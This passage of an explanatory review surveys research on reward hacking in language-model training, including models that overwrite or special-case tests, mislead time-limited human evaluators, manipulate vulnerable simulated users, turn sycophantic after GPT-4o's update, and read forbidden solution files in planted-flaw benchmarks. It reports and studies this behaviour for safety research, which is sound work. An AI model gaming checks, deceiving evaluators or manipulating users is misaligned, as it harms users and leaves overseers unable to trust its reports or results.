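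The last column shows that the rubric was at fault too, since quality fell even with the strong judge. On the medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's response on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but nearly three points lower for conciseness and almost one point lower for factual correctness.

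Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format, and less than 9% rewarded it for being accurate or leaving things out. It is much easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it can be wrong. During training, the responses grew longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones. The evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not train a model on rubrics with different weights. They also ran each configuration only once, and the panel consisted of models that may share blind spots with the judges.

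*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced a testbed for planting a known bias in a rubric judge and observing what happens in training. Gupta and Joshi report that models learned to exploit six of eight planted biases, after between 68 and 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. The models took longer to exploit biases less related to the task.

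### Wrong answers that people find convincing

People judge answers by what they can check in the time they have. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model to win approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes its mistakes harder to notice. The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

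The models trained on substitutes for human ratings, not on live ratings from the people in the study. For the reading task, the reward came from a reward model fitted either to people's judgements of similar arguments or to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the researchers observed that people usually checked code by writing two or three simple tests, so the reward went to any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This substitute agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

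Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 people on the reading task had three minutes per question, and the 10 students on the programming task had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Approval of the outputs rose in all three setups, although the models hardly became more accurate.

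| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts by people, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

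The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise. In the reading task, the trained models selected or invented evidence and built consistent arguments for false answers. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. This code could pass an evaluator's simple tests and still be wrong.

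Rewarding whatever passes a quick check is enough to favour mistakes that the check misses. Nobody had rewarded the models for deception, and the results do not show that they intended it. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on their own models.

These were 7-billion-parameter models, far weaker than current ones, and the evaluators had little time. Later evidence suggests that mistakes by stronger models are harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which model judges had no reference answer. As the models writing the responses became stronger, the share of wrong responses the judges rejected fell from 68% to 17%.

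*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports a similar difference with two recent judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro. The test was how often each judge rated a correct program above a wrong one that had passed the tests, where guessing would give 50%. For programs by the small coding model, the judges did so 89% and 79% of the time. For programs that the two judges had written themselves, the rates were only 59% to 64%, whichever judge did the rating. The sets of programs also differed in other ways, and only two judges were tested, but the pattern fits the idea that better programmers make less obvious mistakes.

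Models can also learn to fool a judge that played no part in their training. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models trained against reasoning judges learned to write responses that also deceived the stronger judge the researchers had kept for evaluation. The models won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who also had no part in the training, were fooled in a similar way.

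### Clicks from users

Paid evaluators try to find the right answer, but ordinary users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down for their own reasons, and some are easier to please or manipulate than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

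A small group of vulnerable users can matter. Suppose an honest reply earns an average of 0.7 from ordinary users and 0.5 from vulnerable ones, while a manipulative reply earns 0.1 from ordinary users and 0.9 from vulnerable ones.

| Behaviour | Average reward with 2% vulnerable users |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.696 |
| Manipulative with everyone | 0.116 |
| Manipulative only with vulnerable users | 0.704 |

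Manipulating every user would sharply lower the score, but manipulating only the vulnerable ones raises it slightly. A model that can identify vulnerable users from what they write can therefore score highest by treating them differently. This is hard to detect from the average score, which barely changes. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

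The users in that study were simulated, but OpenAI soon had trouble with feedback from real users. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the model became noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

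In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including the new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. The company's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish a test of the clicks alone, so nobody outside the company can say how much they contributed.

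Before OpenAI released the update, the model did well on automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The user trial could not have been an independent check, because the model had partly learned to win users' approval.

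The table below describes what happened in these experiments and in the GPT-4o update, not fixed properties of each kind of checker.

| Checker | Usual direction of error | Could the model trigger it? | Behaviour learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher | Rejects correct answers | It could avoid the error by changing format | Writing answers in the expected form |
| Logic checker that tests only labels | Accepts lists as rules | Yes | Listing labels |
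| Short test suite | Accepts faulty programs | Not noticeably, in small models | No new exploit; old bugs remained |
| Model judge with a reference answer | Usually accepts wrong answers | Yes, in some runs | Empty or nearly empty responses |
| Weak judge with a rubric | Accepts unmet criteria | Yes | Partly meeting criteria, or just staying on topic |
| Strong judge with an incomplete rubric | Overlooks faults that the rubric omits | Yes | Longer answers with more false claims |
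| People with limited time | Accept plausible mistakes | Yes, after training on stand-ins for their approval | Convincing arguments for wrong answers; bugs that simple tests miss |
| User ratings | Favour pleasing replies | Yes, with simulated users; probably in GPT-4o | Manipulating vulnerable users; sycophancy |

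## How a rewarded shortcut spreads during training

Some rewarded errors come to dominate a model's responses, as "python" did in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. Others never become more common, like the faulty programs that passed the short MBPP tests. Moya and colleagues derived an equation for when a rewarded error becomes more or less common relative to correct answers.

### Correct answers, accepted errors and rejected responses

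Moya and colleagues sort a model's responses into three groups: correct answers, errors that the checker accepts, and responses that it rejects. They assume that the run is noise-free, and that the checker stays the same throughout and never rejects a correct answer. Let p be the probability that the checker accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are errors. The probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q). Training raises p, but q can rise or fall.

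Correctness falls while reward rises whenever

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

This is the condition from the end of the section on proxies in symbols, with the loss of correctness on the left and the gain on the right. Suppose the checker accepts half of a model's responses (p = 50%) and 40% of those are errors (q = 40%), so 30% of all responses are correct. If p rises to 52% and q rises to 45%, correctness drops to 28.6%, even though the reward has gone up.

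To find which way q moves, they follow its log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), which rise and fall with q. The log-odds change at the rate

p(1 − p) × [(e − c)·(c − r) + q × |e − c|²].

Here c, e and r are directions in the model's parameter space. Moving the parameters along c raises the log-probability of a correct answer fastest, and e and r do the same for accepted errors and rejected responses. The dot product in the middle is positive if its two directions broadly agree and negative if they conflict.

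The term containing q, which the paper calls *hack bias*, is the effect of accepted errors reinforcing themselves. Errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so this term grows with q and is never negative. The paper calls the dot product *leakage*. It is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also teaches the model to prefer errors over correct answers. If leakage is negative and outweighs the hack bias, errors become less likely relative to correct answers.

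### The simplest case

Imagine a single prompt with only three possible responses, one of each kind. Each has its own adjustable score, and the responses share no features, so they affect each other only by competing for probability. The dot product is then −1 and |e − c|² is 2, which reduces the rate to

p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

Errors become more common relative to correct responses only if they already make up more than half of the accepted responses. Training raises the score of each accepted response in proportion to how often the model gives it, so the more common response increases its lead.

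The table shows the results of this equation for two models. Both begin with 10% correct answers, but one begins with 5% accepted errors and the other with 20%.

| Start | Stage | Correct | Accepted errors | Errors as a share of accepted responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% errors | Start | 10% | 5% | 33% |
| 5% errors | 90% accepted | 79% | 11% | 12% |
| 5% errors | 99% accepted | 95% | 4% | 4% |
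| 20% errors | Start | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| 20% errors | 90% accepted | 15% | 75% | 83% |
| 20% errors | 99% accepted | 7% | 92% | 93% |

The model that starts with 5% errors ends up almost entirely correct, although its errors become more common for a while. The model that starts with 20% errors also improves at first, but its correctness peaks at about 17%, when the checker accepts roughly three quarters of its responses, and then falls below its starting level. Even a developer with a perfect judge would see nothing wrong early in that run.

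### When responses share features

Moya and colleagues present this case as an illustration and do not claim that every neural network behaves this way. A language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so an update that makes one response more likely also makes similar responses more likely. Suppose the rejected answers ramble until they reach the length limit, the correct ones are fairly short, and the shortcut is very short. Learning to be brief then increases the probability of the correct answers, but it increases the probability of the shortcut more.

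The researchers tested the effect in a simulation that described each response with four numbers. Correct answers and accepted errors had the same averages on three of the numbers, but on the fourth, correct answers averaged −1 and accepted errors averaged +1. At the start, the checker accepted two thirds of responses, and 30% of the accepted responses were errors. They then varied the average of the rejected responses on the fourth number.

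| Average of rejected responses | Leakage at the start | Hack bias at the start | Sum | Correctness as acceptance rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | +1 | 1.2 | +2.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| −0.5 | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Rose for longer, then fell |
| +0.5 | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Kept rising |

Training moves the model away from whatever the rejected responses have in common. If they resemble correct answers on some feature, this moves the model towards errors. In two of the three settings, errors therefore became more common from a starting share of 30%, whereas without shared features they would have needed to start at half. The starting share still mattered. With the rejected average at −0.5, correctness kept rising when errors began at 10% of accepted responses and fell throughout when they began at 50%. A small neural network that learned its own features showed the same pattern.

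Prompts can also share features. An empty answer that fools a judge works on many questions, while the solution to one mathematics problem may help little with the next. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with model judges, compared runs on a full dataset with runs on a fifth of it. The paper concludes that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve the problems, and suggests that even a few exploitable prompts could have an outsized effect.

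### Why hard tasks favour the shortcut

On a hard task, successful shortcuts can outnumber correct answers even if both are rare. If a model solves 1% of problems and gets another 2% past the checker with a trick, the trick accounts for two thirds of the accepted answers.

GRPO adds to the problem because it gives an accepted response a larger advantage when few others in its group pass, as the opening section showed. In a group of 16, a shortcut that is the only response to pass gets nearly seven times the advantage it would get if 12 responses had passed.

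*Kevin* (2025), which describes training a model to write fast programs for graphics processors, attributes a failure in its early experiments to this effect. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was supposed to replace, probably because only the copies earned any reward. The developers switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, but on some tasks it still took shortcuts, rewriting the trivial steps and leaving the computationally intensive ones unchanged.

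Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested the explanation directly. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, but were not prompted to. In the first ten steps or so, many responses replaced the tests with new ones that the model's own program failed. These attempts received little reward, and the models went back to trying to solve the problems, but rarely succeeded. From about step 25 they returned to overwriting the tests, now with print statements that could not fail. Both models followed this pattern in all five runs.

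The early attempts did not pass, so the growth equation treats them as rejected responses. Training suppressed them, as expected. The later version passed every time. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9% of test problems when it had access to the tests. Without access, it solved 1.2% of them, compared with 15.2% for a copy that never had access during training.

To find out why the models went back to cheating, Wu and Tang made reward for honest solutions easier or harder to get. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to cheating, while Llama, which solved fewer, still did. They also capped how many correct responses could count towards each update, with caps ranging from 50 down to 10 out of 256. The lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to cheating. This is good evidence that a shortage of honest reward drives the return to cheating,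 at least in small models with an unusually easy way to cheat.

### The starting model

Training can only reinforce responses that the model gives, so the model must produce a shortcut before training can reinforce it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number game to study where shortcuts come from. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It returns two files, its solution and the test, so it can also pass by changing the target or rewriting the test. The researchers trained eight models on this game with reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the game.

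Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, a step called *distillation*. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. This filter had the same flaw as the reward, because an answer could pass by cheating. When o4-mini could not find a solution, it sometimes cheated, and about 1.2% of the kept answers, fewer than 200, had passed that way.

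The six models that had not cheated before still almost never cheated after distillation on these answers. Reinforcement learning then brought out the behaviour in some of them. The cheating rate peaked at between 80% and 90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, stayed below 20% in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and stayed near zero in Llama-3.1-8B.

The examples of cheating caused Qwen2.5-7B to cheat. When the researchers removed them and repeated the same training, its cheating stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the problems. With the number of example answers fixed at 2,000, three smaller models started cheating sooner when 10% or 20% of the examples were cheats than when 5% were.

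The examples may have determined how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead. But these are different models, so the examples may not be the only reason they cheated differently.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes, and noted when the share of responses that cheated first reached half. Some models that cheated more at the start took much longer to reach that point. The timing also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt, and it varied by chance between runs with identical settings. Working from easy problems to hard ones and sampling more responses per prompt both made the cheating worse. These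 results fit the growth equation, in which the share of errors is only one of several quantities that matter.

Deng and colleagues also built a simulator of how cheating spreads. Fitted to ten low-compute runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the typical takeover time for a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%. Estimating that time from five real runs of the larger model gave an error of 23.5%.

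### What the training record cannot reveal

No alarm based on the training record alone can reliably detect accepted errors (see the opening section). Moya and colleagues proved two further limits by imagining the "correct" and "wrong" labels swapped on every accepted response.

Suppose we swapped which accepted responses are correct and which are errors. The checker's marks would not change, so training would proceed the same way and leave the same record. A monitor that relies only on this record would have to give a response the same verdict before and after the swap, and one of those verdicts would be wrong. The monitor therefore cannot reliably identify which accepted responses are errors, even given that some are.

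The swap also means that no update is guaranteed to correct the model. An update that reduces errors and preserves correct answers under one set of labels does the opposite under the other, and more data from the same checker cannot show which labels are right. A KL penalty cannot show this either, because it does not measure whether the model is moving towards correct answers.

Like the detection result, these proofs assume that the record contains no other information about correctness. They also require the guarantee to hold for every possible set of labels consistent with the checker's marks, however implausible. People and monitors usually have more information than this. Anyone who reads a program that replaces its own test can see that it is cheating. Khalifa and colleagues point out that in the number game, a simple comparison of the files before and after reveals the cheating without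 checking any arithmetic. Moya and colleagues accept that a monitor may well succeed on a particular task, and that knowledge of the task can rule out the alternative labels on which their proofs depend. The monitor has to get that knowledge from somewhere other than the checker.

### Correcting the model with audits

An *audit* provides outside knowledge by revealing whether an accepted response is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to adjust each training update in three steps:

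1. Use the errors that the audits find to estimate which change to the parameters would make errors more common.
2. Remove the part of that change that would affect how often the checker accepts a response.
3. Move the parameters in the opposite direction, in addition to the usual update.

The second step matters because correct answers and errors share parameters, so making errors less likely can make correct answers less likely too. If the correction does not change the acceptance rate, any probability it takes from errors must go to correct answers. Such a correction provably reduces errors and increases correct answers as long as it is stronger than the reward's pull towards errors. The proof assumes that the audits cover every error the model might give. In practice, the method can audit a random sample and give each error it finds extra weight to make up for the ones it misses.

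The researchers tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The task was to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last pair but wrong earlier digits, so copying the hint always passed. They first taught the model to give all three kinds of response, then trained it for 20 rounds. The table gives averages over five runs.

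| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With audits of every accepted response | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With audits of a quarter of them | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| With audits of every accepted response, without step 2 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took about 72 audits per run and worked almost as well as auditing all of them. Step 2 helped the model improve sooner, with correctness after five rounds at 85.0% with it and 65.6% without it, but it made no real difference to the final result. The corrections were powerful by design, since each was at least as large as the ordinary update it accompanied.

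Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, found that the results of auditing depend heavily on which responses are audited and what happens to the errors. They took a 4-billion-parameter model that was already cheating on 24% of its programming answers and trained it for 40 more steps, auditing about a third of the answers that passed. When they started with the groups that had the fewest passing answers, cheating almost disappeared within about ten steps. When they chose groups at random, cheating rose to between 36% and 52%, compared with 53% without audits. The targeted method also needed only about half as many audits, because there was soon little cheating left to check.

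Both methods scored a caught cheat well below an honest failure, which was essential. If every accepted answer in a group is a cheat and the audit gives them the same score as failures, all the scores become equal and GRPO learns nothing from the group. When caught cheats received ordinary failing scores, even auditing the groups with the fewest passes left cheating at 46%.

Random audits can also work if the penalty for each detected cheat is large enough to make up for the cheats they miss, as in the method of Moya and colleagues. However, the heavier penalty makes the updates noisier. Li and colleagues' own weighted method nearly eliminated cheating on the number game, but the share of new problems the models solved was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with targeted audits.

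The researchers could also often predict whether a plan would work. For each plan, they added up the advantages that cheating answers would receive from the starting model. The sign of this total correctly predicted whether cheating would die out in 33 of 39 runs, although all of those runs began after cheating had taken hold.

Both studies relied on audits that were always right, which is easy to arrange for digit puzzles and programs with a full test suite. Li and colleagues warn that if the audit has blind spots, training would push the model towards them.

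## Longer training and more capable agents

Li and colleagues tested their audits on a 4-billion-parameter model over 40 training steps. Commercial models are larger and train for longer, so it matters whether the same weak check does more harm there. Longer training and greater capability are different things, and people often confuse them with two other effects. A finished model may cheat more when it reasons for longer about a task, and training on one kind of task may change how a model behaves on tasks it has never seen.

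### Where the true reward peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising increasingly hard against one reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' project as the ground truth. They used it to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each smaller reward model and recorded the scores from both that model and the gold model.

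The experiments used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and *best-of-n sampling*, in which the unchanged language model writes n responses and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. Each method's distance from the starting model was measured as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for 1,000 responses and 10 for 60,000.

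With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. Counting the starting model's score as zero, these formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes the initial gain, and β describes the reduction that grows with distance. Each curve peaks where its slope reaches zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
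| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β (twice the peak distance) | e^(α/β) (about 2.7 times the peak distance) |

If α were 1 and β 0.25, for example, best-of-n would peak at d = 2, or picking from about 150 responses. Picking from about 24 million would lose the entire gain. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

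With a better proxy, the gold score peaks at a larger d and reaches a higher value. In the reinforcement learning runs, β fell as reward models got larger, while α stayed about the same. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raises the gold score there from 1.8 to 3.1. More labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data.

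Random noise in the proxy would not produce this fall, for the reason Kwa and colleagues gave about light-tailed, independent errors. If the true reward and the error were both normally distributed with equal variances, half of each gain in the proxy would be a gain in the true reward. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from the reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar responses. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the length at which they stop being better.

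The size of the language model mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. In this experiment, more optimisation eventually lowered the gold score, but using a more capable model did not make the problem worse. The experiment tested only two model sizes, however, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

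The formulas also don't give a single safe distance for every method, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early, since the gold score at any divergence was the same with or without it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall even in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these judgments with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

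During training, developers can replace the reward model with one fitted to fresh labels. If they do this while covering the distance d in k equal stages, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the stage distances sum to d. They did not test the prediction and expected it to fail if the stages became too short.

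### When a better driver stops merging

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the effect of capability directly. They built nine flawed proxies across four simulated environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. They varied capability by changing the size of the agent's network, how long it trained, how finely it could control its actions and how accurately it could observe its surroundings.

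The proxies went wrong in different ways. In traffic control, a designer might care about both journey times and smooth driving but give one too little weight. The designer might also measure congestion by average speed instead of journey time, or measure speed only on the motorway, which could push queues onto local streets.

In one version of the traffic environment, the agent controls a car joining a motorway, and simulated human drivers control the cars already on it. The agent observes the positions and speeds of nearby cars and chooses its own acceleration. The true reward depends on average journey time, but the proxy is average speed. Agents with small networks merged into the traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, because merging would have slowed down the larger number of cars behind it.

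An example with invented numbers shows how keeping one car waiting can raise average speed while lengthening the average journey. Suppose 20 cars have a kilometre to travel. If the twentieth car merges, all 20 drive at 20 metres per second and arrive in 50 seconds. If it waits, the other 19 drive at 25 metres per second and arrive in 40 seconds. Average speed rises from 20 to 23.75 metres per second, even counting the stationary car as zero. But if the waiting car takes ten minutes to arrive, the average journey lengthens from 50 to 68 seconds.

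Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In some cases, true reward dropped sharply at a particular level of capability as the agent switched to a different strategy, a switch they call a *phase transition*. In the traffic simulation, a developer who tested only the small networks would have seen cars merging normally and had no trend from which to predict the drop.

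This seems to conflict with the result for Gao and colleagues' two language models. One likely reason is that the flaws differ. Any language model can write a longer answer, so a larger one has little advantage in exploiting a reward model that favours longer answers. Blocking the ramp, however, is a separate strategy that the smaller driving agents did not learn. Extra capability should matter most when the exploit is hard to find or carry out. Pan and colleagues also counted training time as capability, so some of their comparisons are between shorter and longer runs.

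### Before and after reasoning training

Since late 2024, developers have released many *reasoning models*, which are trained, partly through reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues asked whether this training makes models more likely to game tasks they did not train on. Three of their eight settings, including the data-entry task with the empty file, involve coding or command-line work. The other five involve customer service, email, sales and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

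In the customer service setting, the model works for a fictional software company called AppLite and is instructed to end every conversation by giving the customer a link for rating its performance. GPT-4.1 plays the customers, some friendly and satisfied, others belligerent and dissatisfied. The model can improve its ratings by not sending the link to angry customers. The gaming rate is how much more often it omits the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. A model that omits it for 30% of angry customers and 5% of friendly ones would score 25%, and one that omits it equally often for both would score zero.

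The two LiveCode settings use 80 easy and 80 hard programming problems. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 change the first test for each problem so that it expects a subtly wrong output. The model solving each problem has three attempts, and after each one it sees the expected and actual output of every test. A correct program fails the altered test, so the model games the task if it submits a program that passes every test, for example by adding a special case for the altered one.

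Every frontier model in the study gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. But these models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of reasoning training, so the researchers also compared four pairs of open models. The second model in each pair was developed from the first.

| Before reasoning training | After reasoning training |
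|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral 1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | QwQ-32B |
| OLMo-3-32B-Think-SFT | OLMo-3-32B-Think |

In every pair, the second model gamed its tasks more often than the first, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. (A rise from 10% of runs to 27% would be a 170% increase.) The OLMo pair had the smallest increase, which is unsurprising because the earlier OLMo model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and so was partly a reasoning model itself. The DeepSeek pair had the next smallest increase, at 56%.

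Gaming rose in all but one of the settings. The average increase was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones, where the rate roughly quadrupled. All of these models had trained on mathematics and coding problems, so the larger increase appeared on tasks closer to their training. The smaller increase is perhaps more interesting, because practice at coding gives a model no obvious reason to hide a feedback link from an angry customer.

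Part of the increase may come from greater competence. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that the earlier models had trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry, and a model that cannot complete the task cannot game it either. The later models also mentioned more often that they could score well without doing the work. They may have noticed this more often or just been more likely to write it down.

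The comparison also can't show which part of the training was responsible. The models may have carried over a habit of cheating from flawed coding tests or, as suggested earlier, too much persistence from fairly scored tasks. The researchers would have needed access to the frontier models' training environments to separate these explanations, and they had none.

### Thinking for longer

More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six models at low and high reasoning effort (2,480 and 16,000 tokens for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro). All six gamed more at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three. OpenAI's models showed the largest increases, which agrees with Helff and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 mini listed more train labels when it reasoned for longer.

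Results varied a lot around this average. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. Extra reasoning gives a model more time both to find a loophole and to decide against using it. In the sales setting, where the model can reach its quota by recording invalid sales, more reasoning made the Claude models game less but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro game more. The two Claude models also gamed at least as often with no reasoning as at any other level.

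The researchers tried two changes to the prompt. The first offered the model a way out, such as a command for giving up on a programming problem. This sharply reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but the others gamed about as much as before or slightly more. The way out worked best in data entry, where the rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. The second change forbade the particular exploit, which lowered the average rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Developers usually can't give such a specific warning, because they don't know in advance which exploits a model will find.

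### Tests with planted flaws

People or model judges usually have to read a transcript to decide whether an agent cheated, and both make mistakes. Some newer benchmarks avoid this by planting a known flaw in the task and automatically recording whether the agent uses it.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with 21 text-based games, including Wordle and Battleship. The agent can browse a set of files while it plays. Depending on the game, these may include the solution, source code with an exploitable bug, the opponent's instructions, or a file that lets the agent insert text into what the opponent reads. The software records when the agent uses one of these. It also records how often the agent wins games in which it did not cheat, which gives a rough measure of honest skill.

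Across twelve models, the average cheating rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest honest win rate, 58.3%, and cheated in 9.5% of runs. GLM-5.1 had a similar honest win rate, 56.9%, but cheated in 25.9% of runs. The correlation between honest skill and cheating in these results is only about 0.33, and it drops to 0.08 without Gemma 4, which won far fewer honest games than the rest. How well a model plays is therefore a poor predictor of how often it will cheat.

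The difficulty of the game had a clearer effect, with most models cheating more as the games got harder. The researchers made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and two other puzzles harder by adding disks or shuffling the tiles more. This complicates the question about capability, because a more capable model may be better at spotting exploits but need them less, since it finds any given task easier. It may then start cheating again on harder tasks.

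Cheating also tended to persist within a run. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones, they often took several games to find the hidden solution. Once they had used it, they almost always used it again. The models received no training between games, so this persistence comes from their memory of the run and not from a reward. The analysis covers only three models because the other two never cheated in that set-up.

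*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) later applied the method to practical computer work. It took 89 tasks from Terminal Bench, a standard test of agents at a command line, and added an "admin" folder containing each task's reference solution and tests. Software flagged any access to these files. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of tasks. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions lowered this to 15.9%, and an instruction to leave solution and test files alone lowered it to zero. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general instruction, and the model still opened the files in 16.3% of tasks when told not to read the folder.

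The automatic count reliably shows which files the agent opened, but it is less reliable as a measure of cheating. A note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, matched its program to them, then told the user exactly what it had done and offered to start again without them. The benchmark counts this as a hack, but the data-entry test would not count it as gaming, because the agent disclosed what it did. The hack rates after a clear warning are better evidence of misconduct, although even then GLM-5.2 once reasoned that an instruction not to read the files might still allow it to run them.

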